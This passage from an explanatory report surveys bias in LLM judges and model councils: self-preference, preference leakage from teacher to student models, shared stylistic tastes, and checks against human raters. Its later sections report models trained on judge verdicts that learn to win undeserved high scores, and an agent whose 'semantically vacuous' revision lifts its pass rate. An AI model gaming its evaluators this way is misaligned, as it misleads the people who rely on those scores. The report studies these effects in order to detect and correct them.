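A more basic problem is that the judge's own answer may be the better one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that early tests didn't compare how often a judge preferred its own answers with how often those answers were better. If a strong model picks its own summaries over a weak model's 90% of the time, its summaries may be better 90% of the time.

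### Deserved and undeserved preference

Tasks with checkable answers make it possible to separate the two. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths, factual and programming questions. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. For questions that only one of the two models had got right, the researchers calculated two figures:

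- Deserved share: when the judge picked its own answer, how often that answer was right. For Qwen2.5-72B on maths, this was 96.6%.
- Undeserved rate: when the judge's own answer was wrong, how often it picked that answer anyway. For the same model on maths, this was 86%.

Both figures can be true because strong models are rarely wrong. Suppose Qwen is right on 96 such questions and wrong on four. If it picks its own answer on all of the 96 and on 86% of the four, it picks itself 99.4 times on average, and 96/99.4 = 96.6% of those choices are correct. The bias would barely affect benchmark results here, but it would matter more where the judge often gives the worse answer.

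Across the 11 judges, the models that answered more questions correctly were also better at marking answers, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. The Language Model Council found no such link for advice. Knowing how to solve a maths problem helps a model mark answers to it, but a model can write poor advice and still recognise good advice.

The undeserved rate does not cleanly measure favouritism either, because a judge that makes a mistake while solving a problem may repeat it while marking and so accept the wrong answer from any model. Researchers therefore have to vary the author to test whether authorship matters.

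### Substituting another model's answer

Roytburg and colleagues did this. Suppose outside judges agree that the reference model's reply to Sarah is better than Llama's. Acting as judge, Llama gives its own reply a 40% chance of being the better one. The researchers then replace it with a reply from Gemma that the outside judges also consider worse than the reference, and Llama gives this one 33%. The earlier method would count all 40 points as undeserved self-preference. The control leaves seven:

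self-preference = chance given to own inferior answer − chance given to another model's inferior answer

They applied the control to the designs of four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets. These are some of the averages on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests:

| Judge | Own inferior answer | Substitute | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
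| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1% | 32.3% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |

Without the control, Qwen2.5 3B looks almost as biased as Gemma. With it, Qwen shows no self-preference and Gemma shows a great deal.

About half of the earlier findings of self-preference stay significant against Roytburg and colleagues' control, but most are much smaller than before. In the abstract, they write that 51% of examples stay significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which sounds as if nearly all the measured self-preference survives. In the main text, however, they attribute 89.6% of it to the judges' uncertainty, and in the conclusion they put the part that exceeds the control at 10.4%. Their detailed results support this second reading. The "examples" are combinations of a judge and a task, and 28 of the 54 listed (52%) stay significant.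 The 89.6% matches the average reduction across 50 of the 54 combinations, leaving out four on news summaries.

An average reduction also hides differences between tasks. Self-preference fell by 99% on maths, 79% on AlpacaEval and 68% on questions about truthfulness. The remaining self-preference averaged 6.6 points across eight judges on AlpacaEval and 11 points across three judges on truthfulness. These open-ended tasks are closer to Sarah's dilemma than maths is, so self-preference in a council can't be dismissed as an illusion.

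The control is also weaker on such tasks. Three model judges decided by majority which AlpacaEval answers were inferior to the reference, but two inferior answers may not be equally bad. For the summaries, GPT-4 gave its own inferior answers a 49% chance of winning and the substitutes 67%. GPT-4 may have underrated its own summaries, or the substitutes, which came from newer models such as DeepSeek V3, may have been better. Roytburg and colleagues tried stricter ways of choosing substitutes and got similar overall results, but they recommend human labels for future work.

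### Are more capable judges fairer?

Within one family of models, the controlled figures point the other way. These are Qwen2.5's results, in points of self-preference:

| Size of model | AlpacaEval | MMLU (factual questions) |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | −2.3 | 2.8 |
| 7B | 4.9 | 10.3 |
| 14B | 9.2 | 12.9 |
| 32B | 11.9 | 17.1 |
| 72B | not tested | 19.3 |

The larger models made fewer mistakes, so their MMLU figures are based on only 50 to 70 questions each. Still, the rise is steady on both tasks.

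Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared 20 newer models and found no clear link between ability and fairness. Instead of inferior answers, they used answers of equal quality. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every model's answers to 100 AlpacaEval prompts out of ten, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. The researchers then compared two rates:

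- how often a judge picked its own answer over an equal one in both orders
- how often it picked a given answer in both orders when two other models had written the pair

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, so it favoured other models by 22.9 points. In all, eight models significantly favoured themselves and nine favoured others.

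Of the 13 judges that could reliably spot a much better answer, six favoured themselves by more than eight points and four favoured others by more than eight. Across all 20 judges, the correlation between this ability and self-preference is about 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.57. The study therefore gives no reason to expect more capable judges to be fairer, but it doesn't show that they are less fair.

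The method only partly rules out the possibility that a judge's preference reflects a real difference in quality. Two models decided which answers were equal, and their scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the allowed gap. Three human experts agreed with the "equal" and "unequal" labels on 79.8% of a deliberately difficult sample, which is reassuring, but some answers labelled "equal" may still differ in quality. If Claude's answers have a fault that the two scoring models tend to miss, Claude may be right to reject them.

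The baseline also fails to remove the effect of a preference for style, which Yang and colleagues intended it to do. Suppose a judge always writes numbered lists and always prefers them, while half of the other models write them too. Against an equally good answer, the judge picks its own whenever the other has no list, which is 50% of the time. When both have lists, its verdict depends on their order. When both answers come from other models, a given answer has a list and its opponent has none only 25% of the time. The method would give a self-preference of 25 points, although the judge's preference is only for lists and it would favour another model's list just as much.

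The judge's score for itself is too high whatever the cause, so the cause may not matter for the ranking, but it does affect which remedy will work. Hiding which model wrote each answer won't help if the judge simply gives higher scores to lists, and removing its vote on itself won't help much if most of the other judges do the same.

Yang and colleagues also had the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority of the five deciding the winner. This reduced self-preference in all four models they tested, by 31.5% on average. Asking the judge to reason first sometimes increased self-preference slightly. Chen and colleagues had found that long reasoning helped judges reject their own wrong answers, but Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit with the substitute control.

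### Telling the judge who wrote an answer

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed style by having models judge selections of story elements instead of prose, so a judge could not recognise its own wording. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 elements from a fixed list of 200, and repeated this 30 times. The same models then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

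Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. The researchers fitted a statistical model that adjusted for judges' severity and contestants' quality, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points, effectively zero.

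They then paired selections that a judge had scored about equally and told it that each was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false. These were the average scores:

| True source | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, while the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. Compared with scores for unlabelled selections, six judges raised their scores for such selections and lowered them for those labelled as another model's.

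The effect also appeared with full research proposals. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered scores for feasibility.

The unlabelled result doesn't show whether judges favour their own prose, because lists of story elements contain no prose. The labelled result applies more directly to a council. A judge has the equivalent of a label if it writes and marks replies in the same conversation, or if a reply to Sarah names the model that wrote it.

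### Siblings and other relatives

Council members differed in how they scored models from their own family. The Llama 3 models favoured their own family most, and Llama 3 8B gave its highest score to Llama 3 70B, which the full council ranked eighth. Mistral Large and Mistral Medium marked their own family down, while Mixtral, from the same company, marked it up.

Thirteen of the 17 judges from outside Alibaba gave Qwen-1.5-110B their highest score, so votes from related models don't explain why it came first. Using a related model as the reference may still have helped it. Judges can also favour models from other companies. Mixtral scored Llama 3 70B 22 points above the council's figure, about as much as Llama 3 8B overrated itself, while Llama 3 70B scored Mixtral eight points below the council's figure.

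Models that judge text about images show a similar pattern. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 of these models caption 4,500 photographs and score the captions. After adjusting for each judge's severity and the quality of each model's captions, they found that all 12 favoured their own captions and that some families favoured one another. They suspect that shared components and training material are responsible.

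A judge can also be related to a contestant through training data, because developers often train a model on another model's answers. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a "teacher" model later favours the "student" trained on its answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, did the same with Qwen2.5 14B, and had the three teachers judge the students against one another.

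The leakage score for two teachers compares the win rate each gives its own student with the average win rate both give that student. If GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's excess is (60 − 50)/50 = 20%. If there are no ties, Gemini gives its own student 60% and GPT-4o gives it 40%, so Gemini's excess is also 20%. The leakage score is the average of the two excesses, here 20%.

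| Pair of teachers | Leakage score, Mistral students | Leakage score, Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both of the large results involve Gemini. The score measures how far two teachers disagree in favour of their own students, but it can't show which teacher is biased. If GPT-4o were neutral and gave each student 50%, while Gemini gave its own student 70%, the score would be 21%, almost the same as if each teacher gave its own student 60%. A judge that taught neither student would help distinguish these cases.

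Li and colleagues found more leakage when a larger share of the training data came from the judge, and when the questions and criteria were subjective. They also found that judges were poor at recognising their students' writing, so the bias doesn't seem to depend on recognition. Leakage is hard for a benchmark builder to rule out, since most companies don't disclose their training data.

Judges may even favour models with no known connection to them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity between two models' answers using the formula for Cohen's kappa, but made the agreement expected by chance depend on the models' accuracy.

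If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of questions and they will choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2/3, or 1.3%. Their expected agreement is then 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.42. The full measure uses the models' probabilities for each option instead of only their final choices.

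Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models more like themselves, and the average correlation between similarity and marks was 0.84. Part of this reflects real ability, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a small model in its own family as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, however, Llama scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

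On questions with right answers, shared mistakes can explain why a judge scores related models higher without any favouritism, because the judge will accept a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake itself. Goel and colleagues didn't test subjective tasks. On those tasks, two models might both prefer cautious advice rather than share a factual mistake, and the effect on the ranking could be similar.

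### A test for a new benchmark

A builder can test for these biases in the following order:

1. Hide the authors. Remove model and company names from the replies, start a new conversation for every judgement, and never describe a reply as the judge's own or another model's.
2. Look for relatives. Group the judges and contestants by company, add any known teachers and students, and run all the models on a few hundred multiple-choice questions to find unrelated pairs that make similar mistakes.
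3. Adjust for leniency, then recalculate the ranking twice, first without each model's votes on itself and then without votes on its relatives as well. The adjustment matters because removing a generous judge's vote from its own family alone would put that family at a disadvantage.
4. Have at least three capable models with no known link to any contestant judge the same replies. If one company's models rank clearly higher with the council than with these outside judges, use the outside judges' ranking.
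5. Compare each judge with people, using the 200 human votes per contestant that the builder needs anyway for correcting the scores.

The last step might give this result for one judge, with win rates against the reference model:

| | People | Judge | Judge minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own replies | 50% | 66% | +16 points |
| Its relatives' replies | 48% | 57% | +9 points |
| Unrelated contestants' replies | 45% | 50% | +5 points |

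This judge overrates unrelated contestants by five points, so it favours itself by 11 points and its relatives by four. If the judge agrees with people on 65% of pairs, the margin of error for its own replies is about eight points. The 11 points are then evidence of self-preference, but the four points for its relatives could be chance if only one relative is in the test. Comparing the judge with people also guards against a weakness of step 4, which is that outside models may share the council's tastes.

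## Tastes that all the judges share

Comparing a council with outside judges can reveal favouritism only if the outside judges have different tastes. If every available model rates advice higher when it is written as a numbered list, then a larger council, a council without self-votes and a panel of outside judges will all favour contestants that write numbered lists.

### Voting keeps a shared bias

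Take ten judges that compare model X with a reference model. Readers find the two equally good, so X should win 50% of the time. X writes numbered lists, which adds eight points to its win rate with every judge. Each judge also has a leaning of its own:

| Judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own leaning | +6 | −4 | +3 | −7 | +5 | −2 | +1 | −5 | +4 | −1 | 0 |
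| Shared leaning | +8 | +8 | +8 | +8 | +8 | +8 | +8 | +8 | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| X's win rate (%) | 64 | 54 | 61 | 51 | 63 | 56 | 59 | 53 | 62 | 57 | 58 |

The judges' own leanings cancel out, but the average is still eight points too high. For k judges whose own leanings vary at random around zero:

typical error = √(shared leaning² + typical own leaning² / k)

The judges' own leanings in the table are typically 4.3 points in size. The typical error is then 9.1 points for one judge, 8.1 for a panel of ten and 8.0 for a panel of a hundred.

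A majority vote can even enlarge the bias. If nine judges each pick X 58% of the time and their votes on a dilemma are otherwise independent, the majority picks X 69% of the time. Extra votes also make the wrong result look more certain. With ten judges and 100 dilemmas, a builder who treats the 1,000 votes as independent gets an interval of 55% to 61%, which excludes the true figure. Resampling whole dilemmas doesn't fix this, because the judges prefer lists on all of them.

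A taste the judges share is a bias only to the extent that people don't share it. If readers also preferred X's lists by eight points, the panel's 58% would be right. A builder therefore needs to know which tastes the judges have in common and how far people share them.

### What the council's judges said they valued

The judges in the Language Model Council explained every verdict. Zhao and colleagues read 50 of these explanations and drew up a list of 38 reasons for preferring a reply. GPT-4o then matched 1,000 explanations, from all 20 judges, to the list. A typical explanation gave four or five reasons. These are some of their ranks by how often the judges cited them:

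| Rank | Reason | Did the judging prompt suggest it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More actionable | Yes |
| 2 | More comprehensive | No |
| 3 | More detailed | No |
| 9 | Less verbose | Yes |
| 11 | More practical | No |
| 12 | More authentic | Yes |
| Last two | More gentle, more soft | No |

The rest of the top ten reasons were mostly about structure, clarity and specificity. The judges were slightly less likely to call a reply more actionable if they also called it more understanding (a correlation of −0.14). They would probably prefer a reply that gives Sarah a plan because it is actionable, and one that mainly listens to her because it is understanding, but they gave the first reason more often.

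The prompt explains part of this pattern. It suggested five themes, including clarity and actionability, and every dilemma ended with the question of what the narrator should do. But the prompt didn't mention structure, detail or comprehensiveness, so those standards came from the judges.

Merging similar reasons could change their exact ranks. The researchers' list has separate entries for "more structured" and "better structured", and splits warmth among "empathetic", "understanding", "gentle" and "soft". The reasons the judges gave may also differ from what caused their choices.

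### What people said

Participants in the human study said their preferred reply was emotionally intelligent 60.9% of the time, actionable 55.1%, clear 52.9% and concise only 15.9%. In written comments, they asked for advice specific to the situation, clear examples of what to do and a tone that wasn't too formal. Zhao and colleagues conclude that people and models both prefer longer replies that are clear, detailed and actionable.

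The evidence supports "clear" and "actionable" better than "detailed". People chose their reasons from a form with 12 boxes, none of which mentioned detail, structure or comprehensiveness, so the study can't show whether they share the judges' liking for structure. The instructions also told people to consider emotional intelligence, which may be partly why it was their most common reason. A fairer comparison would give people and models the same list of reasons and the same instructions.

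### Karpathy's informal trial

One anecdote about shared taste comes from Andrej Karpathy's LLM Council, a tool in which several models answer a user and rank one another's replies. Karpathy described it as a simple web app, according to Language Log. VentureBeat reported that the default version used GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, and that each model assessed the others' anonymous answers for accuracy and insight.

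Karpathy tried the tool on book chapters in November 2025. He reported that the models consistently praised GPT-5.1 and put Claude last, but he didn't always agree with them. Self-preference can't explain why GPT-5.1's competitors praised it. GPT-5.1 may have given the best answers, or the models may have shared a taste that Karpathy didn't have. This was an informal trial with one reader and no systematic human ratings, so it can't show which explanation is right.

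### How alike models' answers are

Models from different companies might share tastes because their training texts and methods were similar. One sign of shared tastes would be similar writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested for this by collecting 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. They converted each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compared the embeddings. Similarity is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

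The average similarity between responses from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. It was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries. Both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

These figures sound more dramatic than they are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two sensible answers to one request share a topic, a vocabulary and a format. They measured how similar such answers are when they express different ideas:

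| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| To different requests | 0.05% |
| To the same request, with different ideas | 20% to 32% |
| To the same request, from one model, with any ideas | 61% |

Answers with different ideas already had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest averages between models. Answers from one model still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as answers with different ideas did. The metaphors about time were also similar in content, and in the new test 80.5% of the answers from 15 models compared time to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and people have made that comparison since antiquity. Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be, so we don't know whether the models are more alike than people are.

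Even so, a shared taste in style matters more when answers are similar. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o gave Leah much the same advice, so a judge could distinguish them by little except format and tone.

### Similar writing and similar taste

Models that write similarly can still judge differently. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. At every stage, the models wrote very short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

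Training made the stories more predictable. Surprise per word or part of a word, as measured by a model from the other family, fell by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2's stories and 24% to 25% for Zephyr's. But when the researchers asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by even one percentage point. With only ten story prompts, they couldn't rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most. This is evidence against one explanation for a shared taste, that the training that makes writing more typical also teaches judges to reward typical writing.

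The same training did make the judges more sensitive to length and order. It also made them unreliable when asked which story was "more creative". One Zephyr judge preferred a story with its words scrambled to the original 87% of the time. All the judges passed this check when asked which story was "better". A panel of such models could agree strongly about creativity even if none of them could tell a story from scrambled words, so a builder should test the exact wording of the question on a few deliberately ruined replies.

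### Where people disagree

Jiang and colleagues also tested how closely models' ratings follow people's. Twenty-five people rated each of 750 answers and compared the answers in each of 500 pairs. The researchers compared the average human ratings with scores from four model judges, six reward models and 56 ordinary models. An ordinary model's score measured how well it predicted the answer. All three types of model correlated substantially less with people on answers that the raters disagreed about. For example, the correlation for Qwen2.5-72B, one of the ordinary models, was 0.38 on all the answers but 0.15 on the 16% with the most disagreement.

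Part of this drop would occur with any judge. When raters disagree about an answer, its average rating tends to be near the middle of the scale, and a correlation is lower when the ratings span a narrower range. If the spread of average ratings were half as wide among the divisive answers, a correlation of 0.38 would fall to about 0.20 even if the model were no worse at judging them. The same problem affects another finding, that models agree less with people on answers of similar quality. The study still shows that a judge's average performance poorly predicts its performance on close choices, which matter most when contestants are closely matched.

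Dietz and colleagues call the wider risk a "loss of variety of opinion". If models define what counts as good, they may penalise unusual but valid answers, and a system gets no credit for improvements the judges don't recognise. The researchers cite evidence that telling each judge to play a different kind of person has limits, so it may not help much. They recommend measuring the loss with human judges from varied backgrounds.

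### Training on the judges' verdicts

A shared taste does more damage when developers train models to satisfy it. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes model judges as a solution to the lack of right answers in training for subjective tasks. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025), for instance, a judge scored a model's writing 0 or 1 as a reward, and the model learned to produce writing that earned a 1. The trained model reached "excellence rates" of 92% to 97% on three measures.

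This can work well if the judge rewards what readers want. If it also rewards something else, the effects can build up as follows:

1. A developer trains a model on a judge's verdicts. The model learns to write numbered lists, because they raise its score with little effort.
2. The model enters a benchmark with different judges, but they like lists too, so its win rate rises from 50% to 58%. Readers are no better served.
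3. The model joins the council as a judge. It may have learned the taste along with the style, and any judge that helped to train it may favour it, as in preference leakage.
4. Other developers see the ranking and copy the style. Once every contestant writes lists, the ranking no longer shows the bias, but readers get a list whether they want one or not.

Replacing the judge may not break this loop. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a small model trained on judges' verdicts could learn to get undeserved high scores from stronger judges.

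In a milder case, Dietz and colleagues used a model judge to reorder the results of search systems. The reordering helped people, as the improved human scores showed, but it also made the judge a worse measure of the systems. The judge overrated the new results, and it disagreed with people about which of two systems was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice as often as before.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on AI agents that revise their own instructions, describes a revision that made an agent's explanations match the judge's phrasing. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the paper calls the change "semantically vacuous". The researchers also adjusted the judge until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a small set of cases, but it agreed on only 51.9% of the full set.

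Both cases had clearer standards than Sarah's dilemma. When people can check whether a search result is relevant, they have a good chance of noticing that the scores have become too high. If a model's score for emotional advice rises, the advice may be better or merely closer to the judges' taste, and only new human ratings can show which.

### Guardrails for a council

Dietz and colleagues suggest several precautions against circular evaluation, but a council can adopt only some of them:

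- Don't evaluate a system with a judge that may have helped to build it. A council's organisers would have to ask developers which judges they trained on, and many companies don't disclose this.
- Reserve one family of models for judging. A council can't do this, because its judges are the contestants. Even where it is possible, the researchers warn, a bias may persist because different models learned from overlapping texts.
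- Combine several judges, leaving out any related to the system under test. The researchers consider this more robust than reserving one family. It reduces favouritism between relatives, but it can't remove a taste that the remaining judges share.
- Have people judge some of the same answers, and check whether the two rankings diverge, especially for systems that may have used a judge's verdicts. This is the only one of the four that can reveal a taste common to all the models.

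Researchers need to repeat the comparison with human raters as new models appear. Dietz and colleagues warn that a judge tested on old systems may fail on new ones. The council's rank correlation of 0.92 with people came from nine models available in May 2024. If developers have trained later models on judges' verdicts, a council could rate those models higher than people do, and the old correlation would not show this.

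### People share tastes too

Human judges can also share a bias. Zhao and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena's votes don't show how much style counts with its visitors compared with correctness. People can also like AI prose, as model judges do. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 516 college-educated readers compared passages by professional-level writers and by models. When the models worked from a prompt alone, these readers chose the AI passage for its writing quality in 50% to 62% of cases, depending on the model. Trained writers strongly preferred the human passages, as in the study by Chakrabarty and Dhillon.

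The general readers barely agreed with one another about quality (kappa 0.08). They could still share a leaning, because if 60% of readers choose the AI passage in each comparison, two readers will agree only 52% of the time. The judges on a council can also disagree often on single items while sharing a strong taste, so low agreement between them does not prove that their biases will cancel out.

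Whether a preference for AI prose counts as a bias therefore depends on the readers and the texts. In the experiment by Tutone and colleagues, people's ratings of human and AI stories differed significantly on only two of 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration, and favoured the AI stories on both. The model judge's ratings differed significantly on all 11. It also favoured the AI stories, but much more strongly than people did.

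A builder can measure such a difference and correct for it. In the example of the ten judges, suppose people vote on 400 of the comparisons between X and the reference model, at a cost of €180. They give X 50%, while the panel gives it 58% on the same items. If the panel agrees with people on 65% of the items, the eight-point gap has a margin of error of about 5.7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The builder can subtract the gap from X's score without knowing that lists caused it. Training judges on human choices can also help. Fein and colleagues' trained judges picked readers' favourite story more often than the best ready-made judge did.

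Both remedies depend on ratings that come from people. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers online to compare with the models', they suspected that language models had written most of them, so they left the results out. A builder who pays an online crowd for human ratings to correct a council's taste may likewise get more model judgments. Attention checks help, but it is safer to watch a small group of raters at work or to recruit people whose identity the builder can confirm.
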